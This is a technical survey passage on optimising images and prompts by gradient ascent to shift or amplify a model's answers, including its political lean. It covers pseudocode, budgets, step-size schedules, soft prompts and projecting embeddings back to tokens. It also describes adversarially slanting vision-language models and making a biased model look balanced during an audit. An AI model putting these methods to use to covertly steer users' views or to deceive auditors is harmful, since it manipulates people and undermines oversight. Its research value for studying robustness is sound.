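Projected gradient ascent repeatedly takes a step uphill, then returns to the nearest point within the budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* describes a simple version for images, which takes small steps using only the sign of the gradient and limits how much each pixel can change. The rest of this section explains what the version below adds.

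```
given:  original input x₀, lean score S, penalty R with weight λ,
        budget ε, first step size η₀, number of steps T,
        number of starts K, training questions, checking questions

for each of the K starts:
    x ← x₀ + random values between −ε and ε, clipped to the valid range
    kept ← x;   m ← 0;   η ← η₀
    for t = 1 to T:
        draw a small batch of training questions
        g ← (average of ∇ₓS(x, q) over the batch) − λ∇R(x)
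        m ← 0.75 g + 0.25 m
        x ← x + η sign(m)
        clip each entry of x to within ε of x₀, then to the valid range
        at regular checkpoints:
            V ← (average of S(x, q) over the checking questions) − λR(x)
            if V is higher than the value for kept:   kept ← x
            otherwise:   x ← kept;   m ← 0;   η ← η/2
return the kept input with the highest value over all starts
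```

Many papers describe the method as minimising a loss by projected gradient descent (PGD). The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y), so lowering it is the same as raising the log-likelihood of answer y. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) used PGD to make classifiers correctly label images they had got wrong. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to make vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, give slanted answers. The same loop with the opposite sign raises the cross-entropy of the correct label, so an attack can use it to make a classifier err.

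### Returning to the budget

For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping each entry separately. If the original pixel value is 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a value of 0.54 becomes 0.53. Clipping can shorten or cancel an entry's move but never turn it against the gradient. For an L2 budget, a perturbation that is too long keeps its direction and shrinks to length ε:

δ ← ε δ / ‖δ‖₂

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Since the original image satisfies this, clipping x to that range only brings it closer to the original, so it can't make the change exceed either kind of budget.

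The choice of norm affects where the changes go. Zhang and colleagues tested several budgets for pushing the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 towards positive answers. Under an L∞ budget of 32/255, 44% of answers were positive. Under L2 budgets of 6, 12 and 24, the figures were 25%, 40% and 83% respectively. On a 224 × 224 image, moving every value by 32/255 gives an L2 length of about 49. The L2 budget of 24 therefore probably produced a stronger effect with less total change, because it allowed larger changes to the most influential pixels.

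An image file stores only 256 brightness levels, so saving the result can erase very small changes. An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each by about a fifteenth of a level, so rounding would remove the whole perturbation. Experimenters therefore need to measure the final score on the saved image.

Some experiments have no original image to preserve, so the only constraint is that pixel values stay within the valid range. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes 256 × 256 images optimised directly to raise a model's preference for them. According to an article about that work, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), the search started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. For the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the preference score began near −2, passed the best natural image's score at around step 75, and levelled off near +4.5.

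### Step size, momentum and Adam

Small steps follow the curve more closely but take longer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level per step. It set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget, the most a pixel may move from its original value, in levels. A budget of eight levels therefore gives ten steps, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range and make a few corrections. Zhang and colleagues used the same step size with a budget of 32 levels but ran 2,000 steps. A pixel can reach the edge in 32 steps, so most of the run must have been spent revising earlier moves.

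A fixed step size can prevent the search from ever settling. Suppose S = −(x − 0.05)², which peaks at 0.05. A search that starts at 0 and takes sign steps of 0.1 moves to 0.1, back to 0, and so on forever. Halving the step to 0.05 lets it reach the peak in one move. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this idea in a method called Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the score, or if the best score has stalled with the step size unchanged. The checkpoints come at 22%, 41% and 57% of the run, then at shorter and shorter intervals.

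Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Auto-PGD gives the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous movement 0.25, which smooths out some of the back-and-forth that large early steps cause. The pseudocode above averages gradients instead, for a similar purpose. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions, three of which had the same momentum, on 43 classifiers trained to resist attack. Using the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. Most of its benefit over the versions with momentum must therefore come from adapting the step size and returning to the best point.

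Adam, an optimiser widely used for training networks, gives every entry its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a correction for the early steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update for each entry is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

x ← x + η m/√v

Suppose one entry's gradient is always 0.2, while another's alternates between +1 and −1. The first entry moves by the full η each step, because m and √v are both 0.2. For the second, m settles at about ±0.05 while √v stays at 1, so it moves by only about 5% of η. Adam therefore moves an entry further when its gradient is small but consistent than when it is large but keeps changing sign. With the early correction, Adam's first step is exactly η sign(g), the same as the sign step. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* names AdamW as the optimiser in that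 work, a variant that can also shrink every entry slightly towards zero at each step. On an image, this shrinkage works like a mild penalty on large pixel values.

### Averaging over many questions

A perturbation optimised for one question may depend on its exact wording. Suppose two wordings of a question about rent control have the input gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best perturbation for the first wording is (0.1, 0.1), which raises its score by 0.4 but lowers the score for the second by 0.2. The average gradient is (1, 0), which gives the perturbation (0.1, 0). This raises both scores by 0.1, so averaging gives up most of the gain on the first wording to get an effect that holds for both.

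With N questions the objective is

S̄(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ S(x, qᵢ)

and its gradient is the average of the separate gradients. Whatever the gradients have in common survives the averaging. If the differences between them are unrelated, their average shrinks by a factor of about √N. To save computation, each step uses a small random batch of questions, which gives a noisy estimate of the full average.

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each image, with answers that had the intended slant. They optimised on 40% of the questions, in batches of eight, and tested on the other 60%. Over 2,000 steps, the optimiser used each of the 40 training questions about 400 times, so separate test questions were essential. But because all 100 questions were about the same image, a good test result shows only that the effect holds for new questions about that image. To support a claim about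 a general political lean, researchers would also need to test on whole topics left out of the optimisation.

### Penalties that keep the input natural

An optimised input can meet its budget and still look strange. A penalty R(x) makes unnatural inputs more expensive:

maximise S̄(x) − λR(x)

The simplest penalty is the squared length of the perturbation. If the score is linear with weights w, the best perturbation is w/(2λ), so doubling λ halves the change. Unlike a budget, a penalty sets no hard limit on the size of the change. A score with larger gradients produces a larger change.

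Penalties can also target particular kinds of oddness. To make neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as in the DeepDream banana images, a penalty can add up the squared differences between neighbours. In an area of even colour, brightening every pixel by 0.03 adds nothing to this penalty, but raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.03 adds 0.06² = 0.0036 for each neighbouring pair. Searches without a penalty tend to produce fine alternating patterns like this, and the Center for AI Safety's optimised images look like high-frequency noise to people. For text, a penalty can be based on how improbable the wording is under a language model.

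### Flat gradients where a probability saturates

The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes as the probability approaches 1. How much this matters depends on the score. In a forced choice, let M be the margin in favour of the wanted answer and p the probability of that answer. Then

∇p = p(1 − p)∇M

∇log p = (1 − p)∇M

The table gives these multipliers for three starting points:

| Wanted answer at the start | Maximising p | Maximising log p | Maximising the margin |
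|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (reversing a lean) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50% (installing one) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 98% (amplifying one) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The log-likelihood has a strong gradient for reversing a lean but a very weak one for amplifying a lean that is already strong. It suited Tao and colleagues' experiment well, because a misclassified image usually starts with a low probability for the correct label. It is less suitable for pushing a model further in a direction it already strongly favours, because the target output starts with a high probability.

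Sign steps and Adam largely ignore the gradient's overall size, so they can still work when the gradient is weak. A weak gradient becomes an obstacle when a penalty with a fixed weight outweighs it, or when the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated the rounding problem with a published classifier that had very large logits. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and ordinary PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the attack work much better. They also proposed a score that divides a difference between logits by the spread among the top few, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it.

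Saturation can be useful when the score averages over questions. Suppose the model gives the wanted answer 98% of the time on taxes and 50% of the time on housing. If the two margins respond equally to the input, maximising the average log-likelihood gives housing 25 times the weight of taxes, because each question's weight is proportional to the probability of the unwanted answer. Maximising the average margin weights them equally, so many of the steps may go towards raising 98% to 99.9%. The log-likelihood is better for changing as many answers as possible, while the margin is better for strengthening a lean that the answers already show almost every time.

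### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, but taking more steps doesn't necessarily make the search more thorough. Croce and Hein found that the score usually levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that very small steps don't lead to better final results. A better rule is to stop when the score on the checking questions no longer improves and halving the step size again doesn't help, then return the best input found, which may not be the last one.

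Choosing the best input also introduces a bias. When Zhang and colleagues tested their images on other models, they compared ten versions saved during each run and reported the one with the highest success rate. Some of the ten will do well by luck, so the reported rate is probably too high unless it is measured on fresh questions. Avoiding this bias requires three sets of questions, one for the gradients, one for choosing the input and one for the reported result.

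Projected ascent can also stop moving by itself. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes two cases for steps along the gradient, one where the gradient is zero and one where the input is at the edge of the budget and the gradient points straight out of it. The point (0.4, 0.4) in the curved example is the second case, because the gradient there is (1, 0) and clipping undoes any further step. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee even a local maximum. The input may be at a saddle point, where the score rises in some directions and falls in others, and the gradient alone isn't enough to distinguish the two because it is zero at both.

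### What the method guarantees

Suppose the gradient of S changes by at most L for each unit of distance. A plain gradient step, without projection, then satisfies

S(x + η∇S) ≥ S(x) + η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇S‖₂²

A step is guaranteed to raise the score if η is below 2/L and the gradient isn't zero. In the curved example L is 4, so such a step raises the score whenever η is below 0.5. From (0, 0), a step with η = 1 reaches (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged, and a longer one lowers it. Nobody knows L for a large language model, so practical methods test the score and halve the step when it stops rising. With random batches, the guarantee covers only the average over the questions in the batch, so a step can still lower the score on questions outside it.

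Adjusting an input step by step is not guaranteed to find the global maximum. For example, the score S = x² + 0.1x, with x between −0.4 and 0.4, is 0.20 at the right end and 0.12 at the left. From any start below −0.05, small uphill steps lead to the left end and stay there. A uniformly random start has a 44% chance of ending there, but the chance that five independent starts all do is under 2%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends random restarts, particularly for models trained to resist attack, because they explore more of the input space.

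For some image classifiers, the starting point seems to matter little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images of digits and everyday objects. The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but their scores were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could still exist. Croce and Hein later attacked the same researchers' robust models with fixed-step PGD and with Auto-PGD, and Auto-PGD reached higher scores. Agreement between many runs of one method is therefore weak evidence that the runs found the true maximum. It is unclear whether lean scores in language models behave as regularly as errors in these small classifiers.

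If projected ascent finds no input that shifts a model's lean, the cause may be the step size, the starting point or a saturated score, and a better search might still find one. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended classifiers with a set of attacks that included two versions of Auto-PGD. In all but one case, the classifier was less robust than its developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

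## How amplifying inputs relate to adversarial examples

Most of what researchers know about small input changes comes from attempts to make image classifiers fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs. If a classifier f correctly gives image x the label y, an adversarial example is an image x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters the true label. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels change slightly.

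In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make deep networks misclassify images. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step sign method in 2014. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack networks and to train them. Their defence, adversarial training, perturbs each training image to raise the loss as much as possible within the perturbation budget, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

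### Which way the push goes

The same optimisation loop can make a classifier wrong, make it right or make it more confident in what it already predicts. These cases differ in whether the loop pushes towards the model's current prediction and whether it pushes towards the correct label.

| Method | Pushes towards | Agrees with present output? | Agrees with the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted adversarial example | any label but the true one | No | No |
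| Targeted adversarial example | one chosen wrong label | No | No |
| Hypocritical example | the true label, which the model missed | No | Yes |
| Unadversarial example | the true label | Only where the model was already right | Yes |
| ODIN | the label the model already gives | Yes | Only where the model was already right |
| Amplified lean | the side the model already favours | Yes | Often there is no true answer |

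In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed stickers and surface textures that make objects easier for a classifier to recognise. To make a sticker for the class "tiger", they pasted it onto tiger photographs at random positions and angles, and repeatedly changed its pixels to lower the classifier's loss. Stickers covering 5% of the image raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although their training had not included those corruptions. In a simulator, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with an optimised surface. The accuracy gain reflects images that the sticker corrected, and doesn't measure any increase in confidence on images the classifier already got right.

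ODIN is the closest relative of amplification. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, wanted to detect images unlike those a classifier had trained on. Their method takes the label ŷ that the classifier already prefers and moves the image one sign step towards it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log p_ŷ(x; T))

T is the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. The method never uses the true label. The step can raise the classifier's confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. With a different network,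 it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

The input perturbation doesn't account for all of ODIN's improvement, because Liang and colleagues also raised the temperature, in one case to 1,000. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature generally helps more than the perturbation. The two also interact. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so the gradient of log p_ŷ points almost the same way as the gradient of the preferred label's logit minus the average logit. ODIN therefore raises a kind of margin, which avoids the saturation that weakens the log-likelihood gradient when a model is already confident.

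### What is symmetric and what is not

In the linear example, the starting score is 0.29 and the sizes of the weights add up to 1.8. To make the model switch from answer A to answer B, an attacker has to lower the score to zero, which takes a change of 0.29/1.8 ≈ 0.161 in each of the four entries. Reversing the sign of each change raises the score by the same amount, to 0.58, and increases the probability of A from 0.572 to 0.641.

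Curvature breaks this symmetry. If g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, a small change δ moves the score by about g · δ + ½δᵀHδ, and the opposite change moves it by about −g · δ + ½δᵀHδ. The second term has the same sign in both, so it makes the score easier to push in one direction and harder to push in the other. For example, the score S = x₁ − (x₂ − x₁)² curves downwards, so from (0, 0) with an L∞ budget of 0.4, it can rise by at most 0.40 but fall by as much as 1.04.

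The two tasks also have different standards of success. An attack succeeds as soon as the prediction changes, so researchers can report the smallest perturbation that works. In amplification, any rise in the score counts, so a result means little without the size of the rise.

Amplifying a model's answer to a single question strengthens its preference without changing which answer it prefers, so no decision boundary is crossed. An accuracy test depends only on the preferred answer, so its result stays the same. A stability test counts how many predictions a small perturbation can change, so it doesn't detect amplification either.

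When a lean is measured across many questions, strengthening it can reverse individual answers. Suppose a model always gives its more likely answer and takes the left-wing side on 60 questions out of 100. An input that raises this to 75 amplifies the lean but also reverses at least 15 answers. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal those reversals, but not any growth in the margins on the 60 questions where the model already took the left-wing side.

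### Making a bad model look good

Hypocritical examples show that a good result on optimised inputs can be very weak evidence about the model. Tao and colleagues considered someone who wants a substandard classifier to pass its final test. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 data of varying quality, then perturbed the test images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to lower the loss on the true label. This raised the accuracy of the version trained on good data from 94.4% to 100%, and that of a version trained on data with 90% noisy labels from 9.8%, about chance, to 100%.

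The second classifier had learned almost nothing useful for classifying new photographs. The correct answers came from the optimisation, which used the true label of every image. The optimisation could work even without training. It raised the accuracy of a simpler network with random weights from 8.56% to 99.56%, although two larger untrained networks reached only 57.25% and 40.64%.

Left-wing answers to an optimised input are equally weak evidence that the model leaned left to begin with.

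Adversarial training reduced the effect of hypocritical perturbations but didn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had 84.08% accuracy on clean images and 96.92% on hypocritical ones, so the perturbations corrected about 81% of its errors. An adversarial attack with the same budget made only about 38% of its correct answers wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the perturbations corrected 63% of errors and the attack changed 52% of correct answers. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack had the higher rate, at 53% against 47%.

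One likely reason for the gap on CIFAR-10 is that when a network misclassifies an image, the true label often has the second-highest score, so a small push is enough to correct the error. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found that pushing misclassified images towards the true label worked much more often than pushing them towards a label picked in advance.

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist input changes that cause errors, but it doesn't directly teach it to resist changes that correct them. A variant called TRADES penalises any change in the output probabilities, whether or not it leads to an error. On CIFAR-10, TRADES lowered the share of errors that perturbations could correct, to about 75%, but accuracy on unperturbed images also fell, to 81.05%.

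Adversarial training has a similar weakness when the training data has been changed. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple linear problem in which someone perturbs all the training data by up to ε before adversarial training with the same budget. Training still produces a robust classifier if the perturbations push against the correct labels, but it produces a fragile one if they push towards them. In the second case, the perturbations strengthen weak signals so much that the attacks used in training can't cancel them, and the classifier keeps using those signals.

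### Why such small pushes work

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks work because many tiny contributions add up in a nearly linear network. Their account applies equally well to amplification, but it doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns help with the task. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst perturbation within the budget. They argue that real photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalise it for using them.

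The linear problem in the 2022 paper illustrates the idea. Suppose one strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while 100 weak features average +0.1 and −0.1, all equally noisy. The most accurate classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of 0.1. For an image from the first class, its average score is 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2. An L∞ budget of 0.2 can move that score by 0.2 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 2.2:

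| Classifier | Pushed against the label | Unchanged | Pushed towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 101 features | −0.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Uses only the strong feature | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

The weak features provide half of the evidence but account for ten-elevenths of the classifier's sensitivity. They make its output easy to reverse and equally easy to amplify. A classifier that ignores them is harder to push in either direction.

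To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took CIFAR-10 images, chose a new class for each at random, and perturbed the image until a standard classifier gave it that class. An image labelled "ship" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these images with the new labels, then tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. The network classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected by chance if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

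In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as ships. The visible features now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the experiment's perturbations also contain faint traces of visible features, and attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to them. This weakens the version with random labels more than the version with fixed labels, where the visible features are misleading. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, saw the result as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and trained a network that generalised from entirely mislabelled images without any perturbation. On that view, the new network may partly be imitating the old one.

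*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The method pushes one classifier towards the wrong label while keeping ten similar classifiers on the right one. The resulting images fooled the original classifier 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's images reached only 2.5% accuracy on real images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples. So some adversarial examples exploit flaws of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer to other models.

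Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each type is. They repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Then they attacked one network and checked whether the perturbations also changed the outputs of four others, trained in the same way from different starting weights. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget in this research. Crawford and colleagues assumed that an effect on other networks is a sign of useful features, and supported this by showing that training on examples that didn't transfer gave roughly chance accuracy or worse.

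The result also extends from everyday photographs to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the mislabelling experiment on five datasets and got above-chance accuracy on all of them. On one, accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers use predictive patterns people can't see, but it may not fully apply to language models. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where every example has a label. Language models instead get most of their training by predicting the next token.

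### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation looks inside the network. A layer with d activations has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

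aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Interference is the sum of the small amounts that unrelated features add to a direction they overlap. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an optimiser can activate many together. If 200 unrelated features each overlap a political direction by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the lean score, even though the political feature itself hasn't changed.

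Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks that had to represent many classes in few dimensions. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.92 and 0.97. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

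In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models, and that increasing superposition made the models more vulnerable. In ResNet18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions better, which suggests less superposition. They consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues' more cautious claim, that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't its only source, fits the evidence better.

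These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about an amplified lean. If the perturbation uses features the model learned from data, it probably contains patterns the model already associates with one political side, and similar models may respond to it too. If it exploits a flaw in one network, the effect should be limited to that network. If it works through interference, the lean score can rise because of features unrelated to politics.

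### Why robust models have meaningful gradients

When plotted as an image, a standard classifier's input gradient usually looks like noise, while people can often interpret the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier. Mouton and colleagues compared the two on a scan of a right kidney. The adversarially trained model's gradient was concentrated on the relevant anatomy and stayed stable when they perturbed the scan, while the standard model's gradient looked almost like noise and changed markedly.

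Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two classes whose features follow bell curves. As with the linear discriminant for political probes, the best classifier's gradient for each feature is the difference between the class averages divided by the feature's variance. Suppose two features differ by 1 and 0.1 on average, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second feature. That feature's average barely differs between the classes, but the feature also varies little within each class. A step along this gradient would hardly make an image look more like the other class.

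Adversarial training makes the classifier treat tiny but reliable differences as less reliable, since an attacker can cancel them. In a simplified version of their result, it adds 1 to both variances. The gradient becomes about (0.50, 0.10), which points nearly the same way as the real difference between the classes, (1, 0.1), and the cosine similarity between the two rises from 0.20 to 0.995. Gorton and Lewis offer a compatible explanation based on superposition, in which fewer unrelated features contribute to the gradient when there is less interference.

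The noisy gradient of a standard model accurately shows the model's reliance on patterns that people can't interpret. An amplifying image optimised on a robust model would therefore be more likely to contain cues that a person could recognise, while one optimised on a standard model could look like static and still work just as well.

### Is an amplified lean an error?

The usual definition of an adversarial example needs a true label, so it can apply to a factual question about a tax cut but not to the question of whether to support the tax cut. Stevinson and colleagues require only a changed prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), but an amplified answer doesn't meet that condition either.

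A definition of adversarial examples based on probabilities would include amplifying inputs. TRADES uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the output has moved. This divergence compares two whole probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. In the linear example, pushing the probability of A from 0.572 down to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.0104, and pushing it up to 0.641 gives almost the same value, 0.0101, even though only the first change reaches the decision boundary.

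A large divergence isn't automatically a fault, because some inputs should change an answer. A photograph of a flooded street could reasonably affect a reply about flood defences, but faint static on the photograph shouldn't. If it does, the error is that the reply depends on something irrelevant, and identifying that error doesn't require a true answer. By this standard, a left-leaning model is equally at fault whether static moves it back towards the centre or further left.

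Someone still has to decide which changes to an input are irrelevant. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether predictive patterns that people can't perceive are real aspects of the world. If they are, a model that responds to them has detected something real. Ilyas and colleagues make a related point when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people choose which changes shouldn't matter. For political questions, this choice is easy with static but much harder with the wording of a prompt, where a small change can make a real difference to the meaning.

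When there is no correct answer to compare against, an auditor can also use a standard, such as equal treatment of both sides. If a model already fails that standard, an amplifying input makes it fail by more. An input that makes the same model look balanced during the audit is the political version of a hypocritical example.

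## Text inputs: why words are harder to adjust than numbers

An image can change by one brightness level in one pixel, but the smallest change to a text is usually a different token, which can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. Gradient ascent can still move a token's embedding by any amount, but almost none of the points it can reach correspond to a token. Trying every possible text isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ six-token phrases.

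### The nearest-token problem

Suppose an optimiser may change one word of the prompt "Discuss this new tax". The vocabulary has three tokens for that position, with two-dimensional embeddings: "new" at (1, 0), "just" at (2, 1) and "bold" at (4, 0). Let the lean score depend on the word's embedding (e₁, e₂) as

S = 2e₁ + e₂ − ½e₁²

At "new" the score is 1.5 and the gradient, (2 − e₁, 1), is (1, 1). A step with η = 0.1 reaches (1.1, 0.1) and raises the score to about 1.70. The token nearest that point is still "new", at a distance of 0.14, while "just" is 1.27 away. Rounding to the nearest token therefore restores the original prompt and cancels the gain.

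Small experiments show the same problem in a full-size model, ModernBERT-large, which fills in missing words. The prompt asked which animal says "bark", and the Adam optimiser changed only the embeddings until the model's prediction matched the one it gives for "neigh". The loss fell quickly. After 500 steps the embedding of "bark" had moved 0.8, about a third of the distance between "bark" and "neigh". It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine similarity between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3, so most of the movement went in other directions. After 10,000 steps the nearest token was still "bark". When the search started from random embeddings, the loss also converged, but no embedding moved far enough to become another token.

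Llama-3.2-1B, a small text-generating model, behaved slightly differently. When optimisation started from random embeddings, the mean divergence from the target prediction fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps, and the embeddings moved little compared with the usual distance between tokens. Some ended up nearest to a new token, but the new tokens made no sense. A likely explanation is that the optimiser can adjust a thousand or more numbers for each token. Many combinations of these numbers produce the target output, and very few of those combinations lie near meaningful words.

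### Leaving the prompt as numbers

One solution is never to return to words. A soft prompt is a set of embeddings that an optimiser adjusts directly. It goes in front of the embeddings of the user's text, E(x), and the model processes both together. Starting from random numbers or from the embeddings of real words, each step updates only the soft prompt P:

P ← P + η ∂/∂P log p(y | P, E(x))

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that nobody can type. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested the method on T5, a family of language models from Google. For the largest version, with 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt contains just 20,480 numbers. With 100 tokens, the paper's default length, soft prompts matched full retraining on a benchmark of eight language tasks. The largest model did well even with a single-token prompt.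 The method is still in use. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes turning a written prompt into embeddings and then optimising them with the model's weights fixed.

Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt scores at least as high as the best text of the same length. If a thorough search finds no soft prompt that shifts a model's lean, probably no text of that length will either. Finding a soft prompt that works is much weaker evidence that some text would.

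The words nearest to a soft prompt reveal little about how it works. Lester and colleagues found that the neighbours of a single learned embedding often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the nearest words made little sense when read in order. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) goes further, hypothesising that for any chosen text, there is a soft prompt that has that text as its nearest tokens and performs a task almost as well as the best soft prompt. If so, a soft prompt that strengthens a left lean could read like a cake recipe when converted into words.

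Image generators are a natural place to leave the prompt as numbers, because the user wants a picture and doesn't need a readable prompt. In 2024, Deckers, Peters and Potthast, in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, did this with Stable Diffusion, which first converts the whole prompt into an embedding C and then generates an image G(C) from it. They started from the embedding of an ordinary prompt and repeatedly moved it along the gradient of an image score m:

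C ← C + η ∂m(G(C))/∂C

Deckers and colleagues took one of their scores from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The image also depends on a random seed, so they optimised an embedding with one seed and then tested it with 65 seeds, using only one prompt. The average aesthetic score rose over the run and the confidence interval narrowed, so the improvement was not limited to the original seed. If the search ran long enough, the images could stop matching the prompt, so they recommend that users watch the images and decide when to stop. Their study with eight participants tested a different method, in which people chose between variants, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the gradient-optimised images.

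### Projecting back to real tokens

A prompt must be made of real tokens to work in an ordinary text box. Converting a finished soft prompt into its nearest tokens usually ruins it. Converting after every step keeps the search on real text, but the search can get stuck, as it does at "new" in the example.

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ that keeps two versions of the prompt. It starts from randomly chosen token embeddings and repeats three steps:

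1. Find the real token nearest to each adjustable embedding.
2. Compute the gradient at those real tokens.
3. Apply the gradient to the adjustable embeddings, without rounding them.

The output consists of the real tokens nearest to the final embeddings. In the example, the gradient at "new" stays (1, 1), so the adjustable embedding moves by (0.1, 0.1) at each step. After six steps it is at (1.6, 0.6), and the nearest token is "just", which has a score of 3. Each step is too small to change the word if rounded on its own, but the six steps together change it.

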